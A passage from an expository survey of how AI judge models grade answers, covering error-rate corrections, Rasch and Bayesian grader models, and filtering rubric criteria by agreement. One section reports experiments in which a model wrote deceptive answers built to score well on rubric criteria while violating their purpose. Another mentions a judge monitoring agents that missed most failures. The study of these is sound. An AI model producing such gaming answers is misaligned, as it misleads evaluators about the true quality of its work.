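The method needs at least three graders. With two graders and two possible verdicts, the data provide only three independent frequencies to estimate five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of answers that meet the criterion. A third grader raises both numbers to seven. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which had only two language models to classify code comments, used human labels to set the starting values.

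Weighted votes aren't always more accurate than simple majority votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judge models on four datasets with known answers. Dawid and Skene's weighted method was more accurate than a majority vote on one dataset (89.5% against 88.7%), equally accurate on another, and less accurate on the other two, by at most 1.3 points (70.7% against 72.0%).

### Correcting a pass rate

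Sometimes the evaluator wants to know only how often a model passes, not which of its answers deserve to. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, then the judge's observed pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

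Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 grades 100 answers, of which 20 deserve to pass. It passes 18 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, so the observed pass rate is 34%. The correction recovers the true pass rate of 20%: (0.34 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.14/0.7 = 0.2.

This judge grades 82 of the 100 answers correctly, yet nearly half of the answers it passes should have failed. For a strong model, its pass rate is too low instead. If 90 of the 100 answers deserved to pass, the judge would pass only 83. The raw pass rate is too high for models whose true rate is below two-thirds and too low for better ones, so differences between models look smaller than they are.

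With more than two categories, the correction uses the judge's whole confusion matrix. It would work for the lenient essay judge that marked a quarter of "partial" essays "correct", if the evaluator knew that error rate.

The evaluator usually has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both experts and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the interval. If the judge alone grades $n$ answers, and the calibration set has $m_1$ answers that deserve to pass and $m_0$ that don't, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

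$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

In the example, with 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the 95% interval is roughly 20% plus or minus 10 points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because most test answers should fail. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the calibration set would put about 147 of the 200 calibration answers in the failing group and narrow the margin to about 9 points. If experts had instead graded 200 random test answers themselves, the margin would have been 5.5 points.

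A judge therefore has to be quite accurate before it saves any expert time. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of an expert's time, assuming judge grades are free and unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the corrected rate to be more precise, even in the most favourable case, a true pass rate of 50%. If both are 0.9, the judge helps when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%.

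None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough. The correction still removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, 95–99% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true win rate, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

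An advantage of this correction is that the calibration answers can be better or worse, on average, than the test answers. The error rates must stay the same, however, and they may not when the judge moves on to another model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B truly scored 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of this difference were:

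| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse. Mistral Large, the judge, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma's answers and 1.38 for Qwen's, where 1 is no better than guessing and 2 is perfect. PPI++ starts from the experts' grades for each model and uses the judge's grades only to adjust them. It got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size.

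Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity and specificity for each model and weakening the conclusion when they are low or differ between models. This is sensible, but it requires expert labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from using a judge.

Sometimes no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents carrying out transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, the evaluator still needs people to find out how common failures are.

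### Severity as a position on a scale

A strict grader can still be consistent. If someone gives every bus essay one grade lower than everybody else does, an evaluator who knows this can add the grade back.

The many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to a 1989 book by Mike Linacre, makes this adjustment when grades are noisy and graders mark different answers. It measures quality, difficulty and strictness in the same units:

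$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = Q_n - D_i - S_j - T_k$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that grader $j$ gives answer $n$ grade $k$ on criterion $i$, rather than the next grade down. The terms on the right are:

- $Q_n$, the quality of the answer
- $D_i$, the difficulty of the criterion, which might be higher for "explains who will pay" than for "has no spelling mistakes"
- $S_j$, the severity of the grader
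- $T_k$, the threshold for grade $k$, or how hard it is to get that grade rather than the one below

Suppose a bus essay has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between "partial" and "correct" is 0. For a lenient grader with a severity of −0.5, the right side is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For a strict grader with a severity of 1, it is −0.5. When choosing between only these two grades, the lenient grader picks "correct" 73% of the time and the strict grader 38%.

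The statistical model can separate graders' severity from essay quality only if the graders mark some of the same essays, or are at least linked through a chain of other graders who do. If Grader A marks only Model C's essays and Grader B marks only Model D's, with no such link, low grades for C might mean that A is strict or that C's essays are poor.

Judge models differ in severity. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model graded teachers' written answers most leniently, an older type of machine-learning model graded them most strictly, and people were in between. Severity can also change over time, so last year's estimate may not apply to this year's grades.

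Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on a ten-question survey about hate speech. Many-facet Rasch models fitted separately to the human and language model ratings put the comments in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.916). But on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the language models' thresholds were out of order, so the five possible responses didn't work as five ascending steps. The language models still agreed closely on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha 0.758), which shows that agreement can be high even when the scale isn't working.

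Adjusting for severity also leaves a lot of disagreement unexplained. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model separately to grades of 1,600 news summaries from eight people and from 17 small judge models. The quality estimates from the people and the judge models had a correlation of only 0.37. Comparing only the three human experts and the seven largest judges raised the rank correlation to 0.69.

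Cong and colleagues then measured how far each grade was from the fitted model's prediction. People and judges had large gaps in different places. Judges were especially erratic on whether a summary was consistent with its source, and people on whether it was coherent. Even between the experts and the larger judges, the sizes of the gaps had a rank correlation of only 0.09. So when people easily agree on a case, an evaluator still can't assume that a judge will grade it reliably.

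### The regression in *Skewed Score*

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, extends the same idea more flexibly. It uses one Bayesian regression to include the grader, the model that wrote the answer and other possible influences on the grade, so an evaluator can compare models and check the graders at the same time.

For grades on an ordered scale, one form of the regression is

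$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{grade} \le j) = c_j - \phi$$

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{question}} + \beta_{\text{grader, question}}$$

$\phi$ is the answer's position on a hidden continuous scale, and the cutpoints $c_j$ divide that scale into grades. The logit of a probability $P$ is $\log(P/(1-P))$. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the overall average, and the next three terms move an answer up or down depending on who graded it, which model wrote it and which question it answers. The last term, an interaction, allows a grader to be unusually strict or lenient on a particular question. A similar interaction between grader and model can show whether a judge favours answers from its own model family.

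Suppose the cutpoint below the top grade is 1, and an answer is at 1.2 on the hidden scale when a person grades it but at 0.2 when a judge model does. The person gives it the top grade 55% of the time, and the judge 31%. The grader effect is one unit on the hidden scale for every answer, but its effect on the grades depends on how close the answer is to a cutpoint.

Another version of the regression is for graders who compare two answers. It predicts which answer wins and includes each grader's sensitivity to the difference in length. The regression for single grades could include the same term.

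Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method by following an imaginary researcher called Florence. All her data are simulated:

| Florence's question | What she adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge grade like her? | grader | The judge gives lower grades |
| Which of two models is better? | model | Model A, after allowing for the graders |
| Do judges favour their own family? | grader–model interaction | Signs of favouritism, but the intervals partly overlap |
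| Do judges differ from people in general? | an average for each type of grader | People give higher grades |
| Do graders disagree more on some questions? | question, and grader–question interaction | Some questions are harder, but there is little sign that graders differ on particular ones |
| Do graders prefer longer answers? | difference in length | Yes, especially the judge |

For the fourth question, Florence has three people and three judges. The regression assumes that graders of each type vary around a common average and pulls each grader's estimate towards it, which helps when some graders have graded only a few answers.

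In the most useful example, Krippendorff's alpha for Florence's graders is below zero, which indicates very poor agreement. She uses the fitted regression to simulate new grades, subtracts each grader's average effect, and recalculates alpha. It rises substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. Adjusting the grades for those differences would have helped much more than retraining the graders to read more carefully.

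In Florence's ten-point scale, the gaps between neighbouring cutpoints range from 0.62 to 1.82, so a one-point difference represents almost three times as much quality in one part of the scale as in another. Averaging the grades treats all one-point differences as equal.

Simulated data can show that the regression detects effects added to the data, but not how large those effects are in real judges. The regression also doesn't show which grader is right. A two-point difference between Florence and the judge would look the same whether the judge was too strict or Florence was too generous. Likewise, a preference for longer answers is a bias only if the extra length doesn't make them better, which is why the lawyers' comparisons were hard to interpret.

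### Learning how each judge uses the scale

The ordinary many-facet Rasch model assumes that all graders are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. A grader that scores at random can therefore influence the estimated quality as much as a careful one. Several methods estimate more about each grader.

LLM-Rubric, which Helia Hashemi and colleagues published in 2024, was an early example with language models. A model answers a set of rubric questions about a text, and a small neural network uses its answer probabilities to predict the grade that a particular human judge would give. Some of the network's parameters are shared by all the judges, and others are specific to one judge and must be learned from that judge's grades.

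More recent methods try to learn about the judges without any human grades. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, models the probability that a judge gives a grade of at least $k$ as

$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the answer's quality, $\alpha$ is the judge's reliability and the $\beta_k$ are the judge's own thresholds. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the grade barely depends on quality, and the judge gets almost no weight. The method estimates all these numbers by alternating steps like those of Dawid and Skene. It also learns how closely the criteria are related, so that grades for coherence can help to estimate relevance.

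On a five-point scale, this takes five numbers per judge for each criterion. Dawid and Skene's confusion matrix takes 20, because it ignores the order of the grades and treats confusing a 4 with a 5 as no more likely in advance than confusing a 1 with a 5. Ahn compared the methods on 100 random panels of five judges and measured the rank correlation with human grades:

| Benchmark | Answers | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
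|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| | 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| WMT22 (translation) | 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

Dawid and Skene's method did worse than the plain average on all three benchmarks when given 50 answers, but better on all three when given the full set. AGORA did best every time, but its lead over the plain average was at most 0.027. On the summaries, dropping the highest and lowest grades before averaging achieved more than half of AGORA's gain. For a small evaluation, choosing better judges would probably help more than combining their grades more cleverly.

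*CARE* (2026) addresses a different problem: features such as length or style may push many judges' scores in the same direction. It estimates these influences along with quality, and in its own experiments it was more accurate than the comparison methods. In Ahn's tests, however, it did about as well as Dawid and Skene's method.

### Ranking models without expert labels

Even when the true grades can't be recovered, the models' ranking may be. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, worked out when the ranking can be recovered from how often a judge gives each model each grade. They assumed unlimited data, so the only remaining uncertainty was about the judge's quality.

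With two grades, one judge is enough to rank models if it is better than guessing and has the same sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$ for every model. The observed pass rate is $(q_0+q_1-1)\theta + (1-q_0)$, where $\theta$ is the true pass rate. A judge that is better than guessing has $q_0+q_1>1$, so a higher true rate always produces a higher observed one, and the evaluator doesn't need to know either error rate. If judges may treat their own answers differently, two judges and at least four models are sufficient.

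With three or more grades, this guarantee disappears, even if the judge treats every model alike. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models, and the weights are 0 for "wrong", 0.5 for "partial" and 1 for "correct". The same grades fit two different stories:

| | Wrong | Partial | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, if the judge is always right | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.55 |
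| Model D, if the judge is always right | 35 | 30 | 35 | 0.50 |
| Model C, if the judge marks half of all partial answers wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Model D, if the judge marks half of all partial answers wrong | 5 | 60 | 35 | 0.65 |

C is better in the first story and D in the second. More answers would not show which story is true, because both would produce exactly the same grades. Merging "wrong" and "partial" into one grade doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a judge will often pass partial answers more readily than wrong ones. Its error rate for the merged grade will then depend on how many of each a model produces.

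This result is a problem for the general five-category scheme, but it doesn't make every such ranking uncertain. If the judge marks nearly all of one model's answers correct and nearly all of another's wrong, no plausible error rates will reverse their order.

Vossler and colleagues therefore built a Bayesian model that lets an evaluator vary the assumptions about the judge and see whether the ranking changes. On three of the five benchmarks they tried, allowing the judges to be much less consistent across models left the rankings almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.95. The correlations fell to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro and 0.86 on Omni-MATH. MMLU-Pro has only two grades, right and wrong, so limiting a judge to two grades doesn't protect the ranking when the judge treats models differently. In Fiedler's biology comparison, for example, the raw grades put the two models in the wrong order.

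Vossler and colleagues also compared their model with bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data and takes the judges' grades at face value:

| Benchmark | Correlation with true ranking: Bayesian | Bootstrap | True ranks inside 95% intervals: Bayesian | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.94 | 0.88 | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.79 | 0.77 | 74% | 37% |
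| SummEval | 0.89 | 0.89 | 92% | 73% |
| MT-Bench | 1.00 | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |

The rankings were similar. The main benefit was a more realistic estimate of their uncertainty, though on Omni-MATH even the wider Bayesian intervals missed about a quarter of the true ranks.

### If graders make the same mistakes

Dawid and Skene's method can sometimes recover more than the negative result for three grades suggests, because it also uses which graders agreed on which answers. This works only if the graders' errors are independent given the true grade, meaning that one grader's mistake doesn't make another grader more likely to make the same mistake.

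Suppose three of the weaker graders from the photo example all say "met". If their errors are independent, the odds that the criterion is met are 1.75³ = 5.4, which is a probability of 84%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third verdicts add no information, and the probability is 64%.

The alternating steps can make this worse, because they infer reliability from agreement. Two judges that make the same mistakes will seem reliable, and an accurate third judge that disagrees with them will lose weight. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses such correlated errors to explain why Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a majority vote on one dataset.

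Even unrelated graders can make mistakes on the same answers if some answers are harder to grade than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that Dawid and Skene's model has no term for difficulty. GLAD, an alternative model, includes one, but it assumes that a grader's errors are symmetric, so it can't represent a grader who is too lenient.

An evaluator also can't find shared mistakes by looking for split votes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common measure of disagreement is zero for every unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong. In Ahn's tests, AGORA still beat the plain average in about 96% of panels that contained two models from the same family. This result is reassuring about AGORA's weights, but both methods keep any bias that all the judges share.

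Expert labels can expose such a bias if the experts' grades are right. But if a reader who values ideas and a reader who values style should give the bus essay different grades, at least one of those grades will appear as a mistake in a confusion matrix.

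## The view that disagreement points to bad criteria

An ambiguous criterion can cause disagreement, but error models and severity models take the rubric as given and attribute disagreement to faults in the graders. Suppose two experienced speechwriters check the bus essay against the criterion "is persuasive", and one marks it "met" while the other marks it "not met". Perhaps neither made a mistake, and they answered slightly different questions because the criterion doesn't specify who has to be persuaded, or of what.

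On this view, if competent graders can't apply a criterion consistently, the fault is in the criterion, and the evaluator should repair or drop it. Hiring more graders would only make the average score more stable, while the graders would still be interpreting the criterion differently. The view suits evaluators who have a language model write their criteria, because they can generate thousands and discard most of them.

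### Keeping only unanimous criteria

Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, applied a very strict version of this rule to financial reports. They took 104 questions that people had asked a financial research service, collected reports on each from ten AI systems, and had language models write 14,450 yes-or-no criteria. Three judge models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then checked the reports. The researchers kept a criterion only if all three judges gave the same verdict on all ten reports, and 3,687 criteria (26%) met that test. They then dropped 1,087 that didn't separate the systems, nearly all because every report passed, which left 2,600.

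They had some evidence that experts disagree more often on cases where the judges split. Three financial analysts with about ten years' experience graded a sample of 4,052 cases, each consisting of one criterion and one report. The analysts split on 17% of the cases where the judges were unanimous and on 60% of the cases where the judges split.

Disagreement among the judges is therefore a useful warning, but unanimity does little to rule out a problem. The judges were unanimous on 569 of the 940 cases where the analysts split.

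### Why good criteria fail as models are added

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, show what is wrong with requiring unanimity. Suppose each of $K$ judges gives the wrong verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. They agree on an answer if they are all right or all wrong. The chance that they agree on the answers of all $M$ models is

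$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^K + \varepsilon^K\right]^M$$

If three judges each make a mistake 5% of the time on a clear criterion for the photo program, such as "keeps one copy of every photo", they agree on any one program with probability 0.95³ + 0.05³ = 0.8575. With ten models, the chance that they agree on every program, and so the criterion is kept, is 0.8575¹⁰, or 21%. With 40 models, the chance of keeping the same criterion is 0.2%. Adding judges also lowers the chance, to 8% with five equally good judges and ten models.

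Chen and colleagues checked this on 843 of the finance criteria. The share that survived was 80% with one system, 50% with four, 27% with ten and 25% with twelve. If every criterion were equally easy to judge, the 26% that Luan and colleagues kept with ten systems would fall to 6.5% with 20. That forecast is probably too low, because the losses slow once mostly easy criteria are left. The share of criteria that both survived and separated the systems peaked at 22% with four systems and fell to 16% with twelve, although more systems should make it easier to find criteria that separate them.

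Some of the splits are noise. When Luan and colleagues ran the same judge three times on the same reports, at least one verdict differed in 9% of cases. If those changes were spread evenly over the criteria, only 39% of the criteria would get through ten reports without a split. The changes surely cluster on some criteria, so the real figure would be higher, but random variation could still account for much of the loss of criteria.

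### Estimating how often judges agree

Chen and colleagues instead estimate how often the judges agree on each criterion, which they call its measurability. As with right and wrong answers, a uniform prior leads to a Beta posterior (a Dirichlet distribution with two categories). If the judges were unanimous on $n_{\text{agree}}$ of $n_{\text{total}}$ answers, its mean is

$$\hat q = \frac{n_{\text{agree}} + 1}{n_{\text{total}} + 2}$$

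They keep a criterion if $\hat q$ reaches a threshold. Their main results use 0.80, the strictest of the five thresholds they tried. At that threshold, they keep a criterion with unanimous verdicts on nine of ten answers, which scores 10/12 = 0.83, and drop one with unanimous verdicts on eight of ten, which scores 0.75.

For the photo criterion and the three judges with a 5% error rate, the chance of survival now rises with the number of models:

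| Models | Unanimous on every answer | Posterior mean of at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 46% |
| 10 | 21% | 57% |
| 20 | 5% | 68% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 80% |

The judges' true rate of agreement is 86%, and more answers make it easier to see that it is above the threshold. If the criterion were vaguer and each judge erred 10% of the time, they would agree on 73% of answers, and adding models would make the criterion more likely to be dropped.

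The filter makes little use of Bayesian inference. When every criterion has the same number of answers, it is equivalent to a cut-off on the raw share of unanimous verdicts. It also does not account for the width of the posterior. After nine unanimous verdicts out of ten, there is still a 32% chance that the true rate is below 0.80.

How strict the threshold is also depends on the panel. Five judges with a 5% error rate would be unanimous on only 77% of answers, so the same photo criterion would eventually fail. Two judges are too few, because their rate of unanimity is the same as their agreement with each other and can't serve as a separate check on the criterion. Chen and colleagues found no extra gain from the filter on HealthBench or HelloBench, a test of long-form writing, where they had two judges.

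### Did the filter find better criteria?

Chen and colleagues compared the judges' majority verdicts with reference labels before and after filtering. The last column shows the correlation across criteria between measurability and agreement with those labels.

| Task | Reference labels from | Criteria kept | Kappa before | Kappa after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: recommendations | models | 286 of 624 | 0.851 | 0.971 | 0.589 |
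| Finance: reasoning from evidence | models | 81 of 195 | 0.883 | 0.973 | 0.558 |
| JudgmentBench | people | not reported | 0.604 | 0.743 | 0.127 |

The finance results are weak evidence because if an evaluator keeps only the criteria on which models agree, the remaining verdicts will naturally match labels from models more often.

The rise on JudgmentBench is more interesting, because people supplied the labels. But a correlation of 0.127 means that measurability accounts for less than 2% of the variation between criteria in how well the judges matched people. Perhaps the average rose because the filter removed a few terrible criteria, or perhaps because it removed most of the rubric. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 457 criteria were left, which makes the result harder to interpret.

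The judges also stayed too lenient, giving positive verdicts 56–63% of the time, compared with 47% for people. Agreement among the judges can't reveal this bias because they share it.

Even the human labels are an imperfect standard here. Yang and colleagues found that lawyers using these rubrics barely recovered the intended order of the answers, and Nagl objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. A judge could therefore match the lawyers on every criterion and still be poor at telling good legal work from bad.

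### Choosing a short set of criteria

An evaluator with hundreds of usable criteria may not want to pay judges to apply them all. Besides scoring different types of task differently, Chen and colleagues choose a short set with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The chance that a model of ability $\theta$ meets a criterion is

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

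Here $b$ is the criterion's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of meeting it. For the bus essay, "explains who will pay" would probably be more difficult than "is about 400 words long". The discrimination, $a$, is how sharply the chance rises with ability near $b$. If strong and weak models meet a criterion equally often, its discrimination is close to zero.

The information from a criterion is

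$$I(\theta) = a^2\,P(\theta)\,(1 - P(\theta))$$

and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. When $a$ = 1 and the model has an even chance of meeting the criterion, the information is 0.25. Sixteen such criteria give a total of 4 and a standard error of 0.5. If $a$ = 2, each criterion gives four times as much information, so four of them are enough. A criterion that is much too easy is nearly useless. With $a$ = 1, a model three units above the difficulty meets it 95% of the time, and the information is only 0.045.

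Chen and colleagues add one criterion at a time, choosing whichever most increases the average of $\log(1 + \text{total information})$ over a range of abilities. One more unit of information raises the logarithm by 0.69 at an ability where the total is zero, but by only 0.18 where the total is already 4, so the method favours criteria that separate models the current set can't. Simply taking the most informative criteria might select only those of middling difficulty.

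To test the method, they ranked 15 systems using criteria chosen from one half of the pool and compared that ranking with the one from the other half. On the financial questions that called for a recommendation, 49 chosen criteria reached a rank correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131. On the questions about evidence, the numbers were 28 and 51.

Random selection is a weak baseline, though. The improvement over taking the most informative criteria was small and statistically significant only on these two sets of questions. In five of the six datasets, standard statistical tests supported a simpler version in which all criteria have the same discrimination, so most of the saving probably came from choosing criteria of suitable difficulty. On JudgmentBench, the method could tell the two answers apart in fewer than 10% of pairs.

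The reduction from 131 criteria to 49 also did not use the agreement filter, so it shows that many criteria are redundant, not that the contested ones are bad.

### Repair with preference data

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) used preferences between answers to decide which criteria to keep. They took four datasets of paired chatbot answers. People had marked the better answer in three, and GPT-4 had in the fourth, UltraFeedback. A language model listed ways in which the two answers differed in 1,000 pairs from each dataset, and the researchers merged these differences into a general rubric of 20 criteria.

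Roy and colleagues' original method favoured criteria that often gave the two answers different scores. Brevity might do this for many pairs, but it doesn't help predict which answer people prefer if they choose the shorter one only half of the time. Roy and colleagues therefore kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. They call this a repair, although they drop criteria instead of rewording them.

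With the new rubric, judges picked the preferred answer 68.6% of the time, up from 65.0%, but agreement between judges fell slightly, from an alpha of 0.531 to 0.499. Choosing the rubric with the higher agreement would therefore have meant keeping the less accurate one.

Roy and colleagues also had a model write deceptive answers, which tried to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The table includes two general rubrics from other methods, AgentEval and Auto-Rubric:

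| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Preferred answer picked | Deceptive answers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33% |
| PReMISE, original | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46% |
| PReMISE, chosen by preference | 0.50 | 68.6% | 43% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 68.7% | 30% |

Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement of the four and the best results on the other two measures. Its agreement may have been low because the judges were often scoring things that had little to do with the answer. In one dataset, only 3% of its criteria applied to a typical request. The differences in accuracy are also small, and with the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, the rubric chosen by preference did worse than no rubric.

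In a separate experiment, Roy and colleagues reworded criteria that deceptive answers had exploited, for example by adding a clause about what not to reward. The success rate of deceptive answers fell from 46% to 36% when they rejected rewordings that reduced agreement between judges, and to 30% when they ignored agreement. Insisting on agreement therefore preserved some wording that was easy to exploit. The exact rates are uncertain because a model decided which deceptions had succeeded, and people confirmed only 73% of its findings in a sample.

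An evaluator can also reword contested criteria without human labels, as in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), but preferences provide an outside check on whether the new wording is better.

### Whether the hard criteria are the ones that go

Suppose the bus essay has ten criteria worth one point each. Seven are easy to check, such as the length and whether the essay addresses the council, and judges agree on them 95% of the time. Three are hard, such as whether the costings are plausible, and judges agree on them 65% of the time. Average agreement is 86%. Dropping the three hard criteria raises it to 95% without making the judges any better at grading.

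The filter can also change the ranking. Suppose one essay meets all seven easy criteria and none of the three hard ones, while another meets five easy criteria and all three hard ones. The first scores 7/10 and the second 8/10. After the filter removes the hard criteria, the first scores 7/7 and the second 5/7.

Judges do seem to disagree more about criteria that require interpretation. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted their 931 criteria for research reports by keyword. Their two judges disagreed on 28% of verdicts about critical analysis but only 14–15% of verdicts about depth or lists of items. If those disagreements were independent, a rule that kept a criterion only when the judges agreed on it for all three systems' reports would keep about 37% of the analysis criteria and 62% of the depth and list criteria. In the repeated runs by Luan and colleagues, verdicts changed most often for insight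 and least often for following instructions.

The evidence that contested criteria are more important is weaker. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, kappa was 0.48 for nice-to-have criteria, 0.57 for supporting points and 0.53 for core findings. For the top-ranked system, kappa was lowest on core findings, at 0.31, but raw agreement was highest there. Kappa may be low partly because most of the verdicts were the same.

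Removing hard cases from a benchmark can also make the systems being tested look better than they are. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of software that detects offensive language, found that performance dropped dramatically on messages that human annotators disagreed about.

Many disagreements also have nothing to do with how the criteria are worded. In three-quarters of the disagreements that Rao and Callison-Burch recorded, Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion "met" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked it "not met". That looks like a difference in strictness, which an evaluator could adjust for without changing the criteria. Sometimes the judge lacks information it needs. In *RubricCraft* (2026), a system for grading spreadsheets, recalculating each workbook before grading roughly halved the number of verdicts that changed between runs.

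Particular answers may also cause disagreement. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with two judges. They kept the rubric but left out the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, which raised the model's HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347. This makes sense in training, where more answers are easy to generate, but in an evaluation it could hide the answers that are hardest to grade.

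An evaluator could check what a filter has removed by asking experts to mark the essential criteria before they see any agreement figures. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the share of a rubric's total weight that belongs to criteria an expert panel endorsed. If that share falls after filtering, the filter has removed a larger proportion of the expert-endorsed weight than of the rest. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar comparison for questions. Its agreement filter removed 1,161 of 8,800 questions and left the broad mix similar, but changed how often each label occurred.

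Chen and colleagues report only that agreement between judges rose after filtering. A better check would also use a standard of quality that played no part in the filtering, such as the lawyers' comparisons in JudgmentBench, with length balanced. The evaluator would score the same answers with the full rubric, the filtered rubric, and rubrics with the same number of criteria removed at random. If the contested criteria were mostly noise, the filtered rubric should match the lawyers' preferences best. If they captured real aspects of quality, agreement between judges would rise while the match with the lawyers stayed the same or got worse.

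Asking graders to explain their verdicts on some of the dropped criteria would also help. If the two speechwriters had different audiences in mind, changing "is persuasive" to "would persuade the town council" might resolve the disagreement. But if both already had the council in mind and disagree about whether a story of missed hospital appointments would persuade it, no rewording will make them agree, and dropping the criterion means no longer measuring whether the essay is persuasive.

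## The view that more than one grade can be right

The two speechwriters may have the same council in mind and still disagree about the story of missed hospital appointments. One has seen councillors change their votes after hearing from a single resident, while the other has seen them nod politely and ask for the budget. Some researchers would say that neither speechwriter is mistaken, because the criterion allows both verdicts. If so, an evaluator who makes each grader choose one grade, and then keeps only the majority's choice, loses the information that competent readers disagree about whether the essay is persuasive.

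### The single-truth assumption

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty argue combatively that when many people label the same sentence, the spread of their labels is a useful measure of the range of reasonable interpretations. They trace most of seven "myths" about labeling sentences for computer science to an "antiquated ideal" of truth. According to a later paper on the same approach, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), datasets lose this range when too few people label each item to reveal it, or when a rule such as majority vote removes it afterwards. Barbara Plank's 2022 paper on "human label variation" puts the word "problem" in quotation marks in its title, apparently to question whether such variation is one.

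Aroyo and Welty also claimed that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and that it is most closely related to consensus. The case for keeping several grades is stronger without this claim. An answer about a bleeding haemophilia patient that never tells the user to call for help is bad, even if a crowd of laypeople would pass it. *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations* is more careful. It describes many labelling tasks as subjective, but it doesn't treat the crowd as right in every case, and it says that some items have only one acceptable response.

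### How a forced choice loses information

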